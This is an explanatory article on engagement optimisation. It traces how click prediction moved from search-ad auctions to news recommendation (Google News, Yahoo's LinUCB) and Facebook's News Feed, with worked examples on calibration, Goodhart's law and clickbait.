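# Engagement optimisation: from advertising to news, politics and companion chatbots

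## What is engagement optimisation?

Engagement optimisation means choosing or generating content to increase recorded user activity. This activity, called engagement, includes clicks, likes, replies, time spent and return visits. Social networks, video services, news aggregators and online shops all do some of this, mostly through recommender systems, which are software that selects and orders items for a particular user, usually without a typed search. The companies keep many details secret, but the general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and describes much the same structure at every major news and social media service for which public information exists.

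### How a recommender system works

First, the system gathers candidates. A large platform may hold billions of items, too many to assess individually each time somebody opens the app, so a fast, fairly crude filter cuts them to a few hundred or a few thousand. Facebook's filter keeps about 500 posts from friends, groups and followed pages, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). X, formerly Twitter, starts from about 1,700 posts, including some from accounts the user does not follow, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which draws on code that X published in 2025.

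Next, for each candidate, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Meta runs more than 100 such models for the Facebook feed. Some of them predict unwelcome reactions, such as hiding the post.

The system then combines the predictions for each post into one score, usually with a weighted sum called the ranking formula, and sorts the posts by score. After sorting, it makes some adjustments. Facebook, for example, avoids showing several posts from the same group in a row, and adds advertisements last. The score also usually includes terms that have little to do with engagement, such as a penalty for probable junk news. Thorburn and colleagues write that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

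The predictions come from logged behaviour. Every time the app shows somebody a post, the company records who saw it, where it appeared in the feed and what the person did. Training adjusts the models until their estimates fit those records as closely as possible. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, summarises the method as finding out how similar users engaged with similar posts. Two users count as similar mainly because they have reacted to the same things. Age, gender and location help while a user is new, but matter much less once the company has a record of the user's behaviour.

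These histories are long and detailed. By the essay's arithmetic, somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves records on more than half a million videos. Meta lists inputs such as how often a user has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the last seven days, and how many seconds the user has spent on status updates in the last fourteen.

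Despite all that data, the systems are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Its explanation is that individuals are hard to predict. Over millions of users, the errors tend to cancel out, and the systems become good at identifying what will be popular, or which small group will care about an obscure subject.

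### A feed with three posts

Suppose that the first step has left only three candidates for one reader, and that the models have produced these estimates (the numbers are invented):

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photographs | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| An article on the local hospital's budget | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| A stranger's complaint about a referee | 0.4% | 0.5% |

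The order in which a feed shows the posts in the table depends on the system's objective, which is the quantity that engineers build it to make as large as possible. If the company wants clicks, the photographs come first and the complaint last, but if it wants comments, the complaint comes first and the hospital article last. Changing the objective reorders the feed even though every prediction stays the same. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, would ignore the predictions.

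Neither column records whether the reader was glad to have seen the post. Clicks and comments are proxies, meaning measurable quantities used in place of what matters. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as behaviour in the ordinary use of a product that is *thought* to correlate with value to the user, the company or somebody else. The correlation can fail. For example, *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) points out that people sometimes reply to a post because it has made them angry.

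### From predicting a reaction to producing one

The models in the second step are trained only to predict accurately. If about six in a thousand such readers click on the hospital article, an estimate of 0.6% is correct, and training doesn't reward a high estimate over a low one. These estimates affect readers only if the recommender uses them to decide what to show.

The ranking step shows posts more often if their predicted engagement is higher, which makes the prediction an objective. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a study of X's code, Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction between prediction and objective. They treat estimating how users will react as a forecasting task, and deciding how much each reaction is worth as a judgement by the platform. Better forecasting doesn't correct a bad judgement, and probably makes its effects worse, because the system gets better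 at finding the posts that the company mistakenly chose to reward.

One industry practice shows how a forecast becomes an objective. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) reports that new users who follow more authors are more likely to stay with a service. It recommends giving extra weight to the predicted probability that a new user will follow a post's author, and reducing that weight as the user follows more authors. The feed then shows new users some posts to get them to follow the author, which is meant to keep them on the service.

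Getting users to follow more authors may make them stay longer, since following people fills a feed with things the user is likely to click on. But some of the correlation between following and staying may exist because people who already like a service do more of both. Indifferent newcomers who follow an author only because the feed prompted them to may not stay any longer.

### Why companies measure engagement

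A company that sells attention wants its users to be satisfied and to keep coming back for years. These goals are of little use to software that has to pick a post for one person in a fraction of a second, because nobody can trace a user's loyalty next year back to a single post today. Companies can measure engagement immediately for every post shown, whereas asking users directly is much slower. Facebook does survey users on whether a post was "worth your time", but Stray and colleagues note that surveys on such platforms typically reach a very small fraction of users. Companies therefore mostly use the answers to check or adjust what they infer from behavioural data.

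Engagement is also tied to income. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and daily return visits because these represent the attention they can sell to advertisers. Meta told investors in its *Q3 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2025) that better recommendations had led to 5% more time spent on Facebook in the quarter and 10% more on Threads, its text-based network. It also said that Reels, its short videos, were earning revenue at a rate of over $50 billion a year. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) listed its engagement levels and its reliance on advertising among the risks to its business.

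Advertising only partly explains why companies measure engagement. Netflix took in $45.2 billion in 2025, of which only a little over $1.5 billion came from advertisements, but it still counts viewing hours. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls engagement "one proxy to measure the health of the business". Viewing hours alone would understate the value of live programmes, for example. Netflix expected these to make up only about 1% of viewing hours in 2026, according to its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), yet live events accounted for six of its ten best days for new subscriptions in the previous five years.

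### Testing on live users

Companies test changes to a feed with A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product on live users. In the three-post example, the company could sort the feed by predicted clicks for a random half of its readers and by predicted comments for the other half, then compare how often each half came back over the following month. Because readers are assigned at random, any difference too large to be luck comes from the sorting. Stray and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which engineers try a change on old data, run an A/B test on a small group, and release the change more widely if the results are good. Teams often also set "guardrails", which limit how far some other measure may fall.

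Such experiments can detect the effects of quite small changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a video platform whose average user receives about 400 recommended videos a day. The intervention altered at most one of those 400. During the week it ran, total use among the treated users rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%, and some of the increase lasted for several weeks. The recommender system also adapted to the intervention, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the altered recommendation and the system's response. This is the right quantity for a company deciding whether to launch a change, but it makes the effect of a single video difficult to determine.

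A/B tests are a second way to introduce an objective. If managers keep whichever version raises time spent, the product will drift towards more time spent over many tests, whatever the ranking formula contains. Some companies have automated this. Thorburn and colleagues cite Google and LinkedIn as companies that use an algorithm to choose the formula's weights to raise one overriding measure, such as retention, the share of users who keep coming back.

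### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who was for many years an economic adviser at the Bank of England. In the 1970s central banks tried to steer their economies by setting targets for the money supply, relying on statistical relationships that had held up well in the past. The relationships then broke down. Some deterioration was to be expected after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but in Goodhart's own account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a throwaway joke, that any pattern observed in the statistics will tend to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

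The principle is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". An explainer from Lancaster University gives the example of a government that restricts the sale of wedding rings to slow population growth. Ring sales may well have risen and fallen with marriages, and marriages with births, but couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The policy therefore makes ring sales a poor measure of births without changing the birth rate.

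Later writers have stretched the law to cover almost any case of optimising a metric too hard. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to several distinct failures in which further optimisation of a useful metric becomes ineffective or harmful. The law describes only a general tendency. How soon and how badly a particular proxy fails depends on how closely it was connected to the real aim to begin with, and that connection has varied a good deal between uses of engagement.

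### From advertisements to chatbots

Engagement optimisation started with advertising. In the early 2000s, search engines' advertising auctions began to select advertisements partly by how likely people were to click on them. Advertisers paid, and the people searching saw the results. Preamble's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that by the mid-2000s Google News was also using readers' click histories to select stories. Advertisers still supplied much of the money, but the selection now affected what readers knew about the world and which newsrooms found an audience. Ranked social feeds extended the practice to political content in the 2010s. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube replaced click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click) with watch time in 2012, Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and Facebook adopted a score built on likes, comments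 and shares in 2018. Advertisers pay for these feeds too, but the feeds also affect citizens who have never used them, because users help to elect the governments those citizens live under. Chatbots followed in the 2020s. A chatbot writes the content itself, subscribers provide much of the revenue, and the person most affected is the one in the conversation. Companies can measure ratings of replies, the length of chats and return visits. Meta is now working to combine the older and newer systems. Bekavac and Mayer quote a statement on the company's results for the end of 2025 in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta was working on merging language models with the systems that recommend posts and select advertisements.

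## Why did predicting clicks work for advertising?

Under pay-per-click pricing, advertisers pay a search engine only when somebody clicks on their ads. An ad that nobody clicks on earns the search engine nothing, however much the advertiser has offered, so the search engine needs to estimate how likely a click is before it shows the ad.

Charging per click was a compromise between advertisers and search engines. As Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz explain in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2006), advertisers would ideally pay only when an ad led to a sale, while search engines would ideally charge each time they showed it. The click was a proxy from the start, but buyers and sellers had agreed to put a price on it.

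### How the auction works

In the mid-1990s, websites mostly sold advertising per thousand showings, under contracts negotiated case by case. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and bought by Yahoo, began to let advertisers bid for clicks on particular search terms. Each advertiser paid its own bid, which made the auction unstable. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, one advertiser bids $2.01, a rival bids $2.02, and the first goes to $2.03. This kind of bidding rewards whoever has the fastest bidding software. Google's version, introduced in February 2002, charged each advertiser only just enough to keep its place, so advertisers had much less to gain from constantly adjusting their bids. Auctions of this kind brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue in 2005.

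Google also changed how ads were ranked. It multiplied each bid by a quality score, which at first was simply the estimated click-through rate. The product is the revenue that the search engine can expect from showing the ad, if the advertiser pays its full bid. Suppose that two ads compete for one place:

| Ad | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 1% | $20 |
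| B | $0.50 | 5% | $25 |

B wins, although A bid four times as much. To stay ahead of A, B's ad must bring in at least $20 per thousand views, which is $0.40 a click at 50 clicks per thousand views. B therefore pays $0.40 a click, and the search engine expects to earn $20 per thousand views. In general, the winner's price per click is the runner-up's bid times the runner-up's click probability, divided by the winner's click probability.

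In 2006 Yahoo still ranked ads by bid alone. Under that rule A would win and pay B's bid of $0.50 per click, so its ten clicks per thousand views would bring in only $5. Advertisers would probably change their bids under a different rule, so the actual revenue gap would differ from the one in this example. *Predicting Clicks* (Richardson, Dominowska and Ragno, 2007) reported that Yahoo planned to switch to ranking by expected revenue.

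### Why the probabilities have to be right

Now suppose the model wrongly predicts a 1.5% chance of a click for A. A's score rises to $30 per thousand views, and it beats B. The auction charges A $1.67 a click, which is B's $25 divided by the 15 predicted clicks. A gets only ten clicks, so the search engine earns about $16.70 instead of $20. B loses 50 clicks, and the people searching see an ad they are much less likely to want.

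The model in this example still ranks the two ads correctly, because it rates B as more likely to be clicked than A. A test of the ranking alone would not reveal the error. But the auction multiplies each estimate by a bid, so the size of the estimates matters too.

The auction needs predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, a property engineers call calibration. Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues (2010), in *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising*, describe it as "2% prediction means 2% clicks". *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2021) points out that without calibration, a company can still rank ads by their chance of a click, but it can't work out how many clicks to expect.

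If every estimate were too high by half, the order and the price in the simple auction above would stay the same, because the error cancels out. Errors are harmful when they affect some ads more than others. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) reports that Google therefore compared predicted and observed click rates within many slices of its data, as well as on average. Where the predictions for a slice were too high or too low, a separate step adjusted them to match the observed rates.

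Calibration isn't enough, however. If A and B appear equally often, a model that gives both a 3% chance of a click is perfectly calibrated on average. But A then wins the place at $0.50 a click, and the search engine earns the same $5 as it would by ignoring click probabilities. The model also has to distinguish the ads people are more likely to click, and for that it needs information about the ads.

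### How a model learns to predict clicks

That information comes as features, which are facts such as the words in the ad's title, the search term, the time of day or the user's location. Logistic regression, the standard early method, gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. It then converts the sum *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A sum of −4.6 gives a probability of about 1%, and a sum of −2.9 gives about 5%.

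Training chooses the weights to minimise log loss, a penalty for bad predictions. If the model predicts probability *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when the user clicks and −ln(1 − *p*) when the user doesn't. For ad B, whose true rate is 5%, the average penalty is about 0.199 if the model predicts 5%. Predicting 1% raises it to 0.240, and predicting 10% raises it to 0.215. The true rate always gives the lowest average penalty, so models trained this way tend towards calibration. They can still be miscalibrated if a relevant feature is absent or the model is too simple for the data.

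Click data arrive all day, so the large systems update their weights continuously, a method called online learning. After each showing of an ad, the model adjusts the weights of the features involved in proportion to the difference between its prediction and the result. If it predicted a 5% chance of a click and the user doesn't click, the weights move down by a step proportional to 0.05. If the user clicks, they move up by a step proportional to 0.95, which is 19 times as large. When users click on five of every hundred showings, the upward and downward steps cancel out and the estimate settles at about 5%.

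### From new ads to deep networks

Richardson and colleagues at Microsoft studied ads with little or no history. Counting clicks is slow, because an ad with a true click-through rate of 5% must be shown about 1,000 times before one can be 85% confident that the measured rate is within one percentage point. Position also distorts the count, because clicks fall by as much as 90% from the top of the page to the bottom. The researchers corrected for this by estimating the chance that someone who saw the ad would click on it.

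Researchers trained a logistic regression on a sample of over a million ads from 10,000 advertisers and tested it on advertisers that were not in the training data. Its prediction error was about 29% lower than that from predicting the average click rate for every ad. About 20 points of that reduction came from using the click rates of other ads for the same or related search terms, and about four more came from the ad's wording and appearance. Most of the rest came from how narrowly the advertiser had chosen its search terms. The model's advantage lasted for roughly the first 100 views of an ad, after which the ad's own click record was about as informative.

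Microsoft then held an internal competition for the best click predictor. The winner, adPredictor, began handling all search advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine in the summer of 2009 (Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, 2010, *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*). It resembled logistic regression, but for every weight it stored both a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty. New data changed the more uncertain weights by larger amounts.

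The uncertainty was useful because the model's predictions decide which ads people see, and so which ads appear in its future training data. An ad with 3 clicks from 12 showings has a lower measured rate than one with 30 clicks from 100, but it could easily be the better ad, and a system that always picks the higher estimate may never show it often enough to reveal this. This feedback loop also makes models difficult to test on old data. *Predictive Model Performance*, another Microsoft study, by Yi, Chen and colleagues, reports that offline scores often differed substantially from live performance.

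By 2013 Google's model for predicting ad clicks had billions of weights and made billions of predictions a day. One problem was that some features appear constantly and others hardly ever. In a talk on the system, McMahan and colleagues compared a million training examples from English searches in the United States with a hundred from Icelandic searches in Iceland. If the updates are small, the model never learns about Iceland, but if they are large, its American estimates swing wildly. The engineers gave every feature its own step size, which shrinks as data accumulate. They considered a 1% improvement large, and this change reduced one measure of error, the chance that the model rates a random unclicked ad above a random clicked one, by 11.2%.

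Facebook had over 750 million daily users and more than a million active advertisers when it published *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014). Its model combined boosted decision trees with logistic regression. A decision tree sorts ad showings into groups by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and in boosting, each new tree concentrates on the errors left by earlier trees. The combined model beat either method alone by over 3%. Richardson and colleagues had tried boosted trees alone in 2007 and found no significant improvement over logistic regression.

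Trees help because they can pick up combinations of features. An ad for umbrellas may do well only when it is raining. Plain logistic regression adds up the weights for "umbrella" and "rain" separately, so it can't represent this unless an engineer supplies the combination as a feature. *Click-Through Rate Prediction in Online Advertising* (Yang and Zhai, 2022) identifies this as the method's main weakness. *A comprehensive survey on advertising click-through rate prediction algorithm* (Bai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces the methods that followed. Between 2012 and 2014 the industry took up factorisation machines, which describe each feature by a short list of numbers and can therefore estimate the effect of pairs that rarely occur together. Deep neural networks arrived around 2016. From 2017 many models added attention, a technique that gives more weight to the parts of a user's history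 that are relevant to the ad. These methods were far more powerful but still estimated the same quantity as in 2007, the probability of a click.

### What kept the objective in check

Search engines never ranked ads by predicted clicks alone. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues illustrate this with three ads for the search "flowers". The first bids $1.00 and has a 10% chance of a click, the second bids $2.00 and has a 4% chance, and the third bids $0.10 and has a 50% chance. The third ad ranks last despite its high chance of a click, because its advertiser will pay only ten cents. Advertisers had to pay for every click, and few would pay much for clicks that did them no good.

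Advertisers could also compare clicks with sales. Suppose that ad B makes one sale per thousand views, worth $25 in profit before advertising costs. If those views bring 50 clicks, each click is worth $0.50, and B's owner bids that amount. The owner then rewrites the ad with a misleading promise and gets 100 clicks, but still only one sale, so each click is now worth $0.25. If the owner leaves the bid at $0.50, B's score doubles to $50, and the owner may start paying, say, $40 per thousand views to make $25. An owner who doesn't notice this will eventually use up the advertising budget. If the owner instead cuts the bid to $0.25, the score returns to $25, and the owner has gained nothing from the misleading promise.

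Probably the most important difference between an advertiser and, for example, a news publisher with a misleading headline is that the advertiser pays for the extra clicks. This gives advertisers a reason to lower their bids when clicks produce fewer sales, but they have to measure their sales to do so, and small advertisers may take a long time to see a change. At one sale per 50 clicks, 200 clicks produce about four sales, and a drop to two could easily be due to chance.

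The page layout also limited the harm from a badly chosen ad. Edelman and colleagues describe search ads in 2006 as clearly distinguishable from the ordinary results, and Richardson and colleagues put the usual number on the first page at between five and eight. A bad ad wasted some of that space, but people could ignore it and use the ordinary results. They had also just typed in what they were looking for, so a click was better evidence of interest than it would be on a page they were reading for some other reason.

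Click prediction brought the interests of advertisers, users and search engines closer together than ranking by bid alone had done, but it did not fully align them. If A raised its bid to $3.00, its score would be $30 and it would beat B, although users are five times as likely to click on B. McMahan and colleagues were therefore too generous when they argued in their talk that search advertising aligns everybody's incentives. They reasoned that the search engine earns money only from clicks, so it wants to show relevant ads, which are also what users want. Graepel and colleagues are more candid, and write that the three groups have "different, even contradictory objectives".

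### Misleading ads and accidental clicks

Clicks look the same in the record whether they came from satisfied customers, people who followed a false promise, or people who tapped by accident while scrolling. A model trained on that record learns to predict all of them, including the worthless ones. Graepel and colleagues note that users see the advertiser's page only after clicking. A bad page may eventually harm the advertiser's reputation and lower its click rate, but by then many people will have visited it.

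Richardson and colleagues called click estimation "adversarial", because advertisers want the search engine to overestimate their click rates. They recommended using many overlapping features, so that a manipulator would have to distort more of them at once. They also found that words such as "official" and "version" were associated with higher click rates, and words such as "deals", "trial" and "gift" with lower ones, which they interpreted as a preference for established businesses over special offers. This was an informal reading of the model's weights, and it covers only ads whose owners managed their own accounts, but it suggests that people searching in 2007 weren't easily lured by special offers.

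Checking clicks against sales doesn't protect users from a fraudulent ad that sells well. The advertiser profits from each deceived customer, so it bids more and wins more auctions.

Clicks were an even weaker proxy in display advertising, the banners and pictures that appear beside articles and other content. The abstract of Provost's 2010 workshop keynote, *Machine Learning for Display Advertising*, lists the "relative irrelevance of clicks on ads" among the ways display differs from search. Somebody may see a banner for a car, never click on it, and visit a dealer a month later, and the people who do click may not be the ones who buy.

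### Quality scores and conversion prediction

Search companies responded partly by widening the quality score. By 2006 Google's score included factors besides the click-through rate. The Google Patents record for *Predicting ad quality* (2007) lists a related Google application from December 2005 for estimating an ad's quality from what users did. According to *About Ad Rank*, Google's current score includes the expected click-through rate, the ad's relevance and the experience of the page behind it. Ads that score below Google's minimums, described in *Ad Rank thresholds*, don't appear. Advertisers with better ads often pay less per click. An advertiser with a misleading ad may therefore have to bid more for the same place, or may lose it whatever the bid, even if the ad attracts plenty of clicks.

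The other fix was to predict what happens after the click. Advertisers use the word "conversion" for a result they want, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Google offers automated bidding that uses machine learning to aim for conversions, or their total value, in every auction. If a sale is worth $25 and a user has a 2% chance of buying after a click, that user's click is worth $0.50. If the chance is 0.2%, perhaps because most clicks in that setting are accidental, the click is worth $0.05. The advertiser no longer has to discover the problem and lower its bid for everyone.

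Conversions are much harder to predict than clicks because there are far fewer of them to learn from. In the example of ad B, a thousand views produce 50 clicks but only one sale. The sale may also happen days later on a website the search engine can't observe, so the search engine relies on the advertiser to report it. Clicks therefore remain in heavy use, and Phillips, Pop and colleagues, describing Google's search advertising models, call them a common primary signal of how useful an ad is to users. Conversions also measure the advertiser's gain better than the buyer's. A purchase that the buyer regrets a week later still counts as a success unless the advertiser reports a refund.

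## How did click prediction come to choose the news?

News sites began using clicks to recommend stories in the mid-2000s, while search engines were building their first click models for advertisements. Google's and Yahoo's published papers don't support the idea that one kind of system grew out of the other, although the two look similar. The link from advertising to news is documented at Facebook. An engineer who had worked on ad prediction at Microsoft ran a similar team there, and the people who ranked the news feed then asked for its methods.

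The news systems had no equivalent of the advertiser's bid. A publisher paid nothing when a reader clicked, and there was no later sale from which to judge whether the click had been worth anything.

### Google News

In 2007 Google News gathered articles from more than 4,500 sources. Readers who signed in and let Google record their searches and clicks also saw three recommended stories below the main headlines. *Google News Personalization* (Das, Datar and colleagues, 2007) describes how Google chose those stories.

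The system used collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar histories have chosen, and ignored the articles' content. One measure of similarity was the number of stories that two readers had both clicked on, divided by the number that either had clicked on. If one reader has clicked on four stories and another on five, with three in common, they have clicked on six stories between them and their similarity is 3/6. A procedure called MinHash sorted readers into groups, and readers with more overlap were more likely to share a group. A story scored well for a reader if many people in that reader's groups had clicked on it. Google added scores from a second grouping method and from counts of which stories the same people read, and used live experiments to set the weight of each score.

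These scores weren't click probabilities. They only had to rank stories for a list of three, so they didn't need calibration. Das and colleagues present their work as part of research on recommending films, newsgroup posts and Amazon's products, and don't mention Google's ad models. Their system ran on Google's general tools for storing and processing data, but any closer connection with advertising is inferred from the fact that both the news and ad systems learned from clicks.

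Google also used clicks to judge the results. It mixed stories from competing methods into a single list and counted which method's stories got more clicks. Over five to six months and millions of readers, the personalised methods averaged 38% more clicks than recommending whatever was popular at the time. The popular stories sometimes got more clicks when there was big celebrity news, such as the romance between Katie Holmes and Tom Cruise.

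Das and colleagues knew that a click was a noisier sign of approval than a purchase or a star rating, and that it couldn't record dislike. They thought this would matter less on Google News, because readers saw a clean extract from each story before clicking. They worried more that an interested reader might learn enough from the extract and never click. Their view was reasonable as long as publishers weren't writing for the recommender.

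Google later took into account the subject matter of articles, which its first system had ignored. In *Personalized News Recommendation Based on Click Behavior* (2010), Liu, Pedersen and Dolan studied how readers' interests changed over time and built a profile of each reader's interests from past clicks.

### Yahoo's front page

The most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page showed four articles, one of them featured with a large picture. Human editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tried to have software choose the featured article for each visitor.

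New articles, like new ads, have no click record, so the software has to try them out, and each trial may waste a place that a proven article could have filled. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must decide which slot machine to play. Li and colleagues' method, LinUCB, adds a bonus to the estimated click rate of any article about which it has little information. It works as follows:

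1. Describe the visitor with a short list of numbers, *x*. Yahoo used six, of which five recorded how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers and the sixth was always 1.
2. For each article, estimate this visitor's chance of clicking as *θ*·*x*. The weights *θ* come from a regression on the article's earlier showings.
3. Add a bonus for uncertainty, *α*√(*x*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*x*). The matrix *A* summarises the visitors who have already seen the article, and it grows with every showing. The bonus is therefore large if few similar people have seen the article. Engineers choose *α* to set how much the system experiments.
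4. Feature the article with the highest total.
5. Record whether the visitor clicked, and update *θ* and *A* for that article.

The arithmetic is easier to follow if every visitor counts as identical, so that *x* is just 1. The estimate is then clicks divided by one more than the number of showings, and the bonus is *α* divided by the square root of that same number. With *α* set to 1 and two invented articles, the totals are:

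| Article | Showings | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 9,999 | 500 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| New | 399 | 16 | 4% | 5% | 9% |

LinUCB features the new article, although its estimated click rate is lower. If that rate stays at 4%, the bonus shrinks to 2% after about 2,500 showings, and LinUCB features the established article again.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors. For each visit in turn, they checked which article LinUCB would have picked. If Yahoo had shown that article, they counted the visit and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they discarded the visit. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, the remaining visits were a fair sample, which avoids the usual difficulty of testing a new recommender on data that an older one has shaped.

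LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a simpler method that usually showed everybody the article with the best click rate and occasionally tried a random one. The simpler method got about 60% more clicks than random choice, so most of the improvement came from identifying popular articles. LinUCB also beat a hypothetical system that knew in advance which articles would do best overall but ignored differences between readers, so personalisation added clicks that popularity alone couldn't.

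Li and colleagues cite displaying advertisements as a related problem and list online advertising among the uses they hope to investigate next, so in this paper the method was moving from news towards advertising. Yahoo's editors also provided a safeguard that didn't depend on a bid, because they could reject an article with a misleading headline before the software promoted it.

### The case for personalised news

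Personalisation can help an article of fairly narrow interest reach interested readers without taking up space on everybody else's page. In an extreme example from the Yahoo results, one article's click rate was 1.31 times the average when Yahoo showed it to visitors at random, and 3.03 times the average when an algorithm chose the visitors.

Personalisation also helps people who don't know what to search for. Das and colleagues describe them as arriving at a site with the attitude "show me something interesting". Google News handled several million stories a month, far more than any team of editors could read, and a single front page for all readers could show only a few of them.

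Even before recommender systems arrived, newspapers chose front pages partly to sell copies, and by the early 2010s many newsrooms could watch clicks on their stories in real time. But an editor who sees that a story is popular can still run a less popular one about the hospital budget, while a system built to maximise clicks will do that only if somebody adds a rule for it.

### Facebook's News Feed

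Facebook's feed began as a way to keep up with friends. It launched on 5 September 2006, according to Fortune (2016), and the announcement promised that users would know "when your crush is single again". *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies* (Arrington, 2006) reported that a group protesting against the feed had nearly 100,000 members within a day. At first, staff adjusted the ranking by hand. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, based partly on a 2013 interview with the engineer in charge of ranking, says they moved photographs up a little or other kinds of post down, partly in response to angry emails.

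A formula called EdgeRank came next. It scored each item by its "edges", Facebook's word for actions connected with the item, such as comments and likes. The Next Web (2011) lists the three parts of the formula as affinity (how close the user was to the person acting), weight (the type of action) and time. Search Engine Watch explains that each type of action had its own default weight. EdgeRank multiplied the three numbers for each edge, then added up the results. For example, a recent comment from a close friend might have an affinity of 0.9, a weight of 4 and a time factor of 0.5, which would add 1.8 to the score. A like from an acquaintance at the same moment might add 0.2 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.1. Unlike an ad model, EdgeRank scored past actions rather than estimating what a particular user would do next.

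Machine learning replaced EdgeRank in about early 2011, going by the dates in MarTech's article. By August 2013 the ranking model had around 100,000 weights. For every story it estimated the probability that the user would like it and the probability that the user would hide it. A typical user had about 1,500 potential stories a day, of which Facebook showed about 300, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*

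Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, one of the Microsoft researchers behind adPredictor, links click prediction in advertising to Facebook's News Feed. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports that he joined Facebook in 2012 and was soon managing a similar team for its ads. Within a year the team had cut the time needed to build, train and test a model from between six and eight weeks to one week. The News Feed team then wanted to use the same techniques to predict likes and shares. The evidence for this step is good, because Hao interviewed Quiñonero Candela and other current and former employees. Facebook was already ranking the feed with machine learning before he arrived, so the ad team's methods can't have been the origin of the feed's models, but they probably made those models better and much quicker to produce.

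Facebook's ad and feed systems later shared software as well. In late 2014 the company began building a common system for training models, FBLearner Flow. By May 2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used it and it had trained over a million models, according to Facebook (2016). @Scale, an engineering conference series, lists "ranking News Feed stories and matching users to ads" among the system's uses. In 2013 the algorithms for ads and for the feed were separate, but a user's clicks on ads could influence which posts appeared in the feed, according to MarTech.

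Facebook did not use its advertising auction to rank unpaid posts. In *Facebook tunes ranking of stories in news feeds* (2013), Will Cathcart, a Facebook product manager, told AFP that the company first worked out the most relevant order for unpaid posts and then created slots for advertising. Unpaid posts had no bids, so Facebook had to decide itself how much a like or a share was worth. Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested each new model on a small group of users and discarded it if engagement (likes, comments and shares) fell too much.

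News articles became a larger part of this system in December 2013. Facebook's *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (2013) promised to show high-quality articles more prominently than "meme photos", and to put up to three related articles below one that a user had clicked on. In June 2016 the company said, in a statement that Fortune quoted, that it was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about". Although it may not have picked individual issues, Facebook had chosen the rule that determined which articles people saw, and had changed it to favour some publishers over others.

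Twitter made a similar change in 2016. Its timeline had mostly shown the newest posts first, but now it began with a selection of posts that Twitter expected each user to care about. This clearly resembles ad ranking, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that Twitter's engineers took anything from its ad models.

### Clickbait

An advertiser pays for the extra clicks that a misleading ad attracts, but a publisher can profit from clicks on a misleading headline. If the headline doubles the visits to an article, the publisher can sell roughly twice as many views to advertisers, at least until readers learn to distrust the site.

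Facebook acknowledged the problem of click-bait in August 2014. In *News Feed FYI*, two of its employees, El-Arini and Tang (2014), defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such posts had become prominent in the feed because they attracted many clicks. Yet 80% of respondents to a Facebook survey preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article, according to PBS's *Facebook continues to battle click-bait* (2014).

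Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Explains How Their Spam Algorithm Will Fight Click Bait* (2014) describes two signals that the company added to its ranking. One was how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking a link. The other compared the number of people who clicked on a link with the number who discussed it or shared it with friends. Like an advertiser's sales figures, these signals measured what happened after the click, but much more crudely. Digiday pointed out that a test based on reading time could punish publishers that deliver news efficiently. Somebody who needed only ten seconds to learn that a storm had closed the local schools would look much like somebody who had been tricked into clicking.

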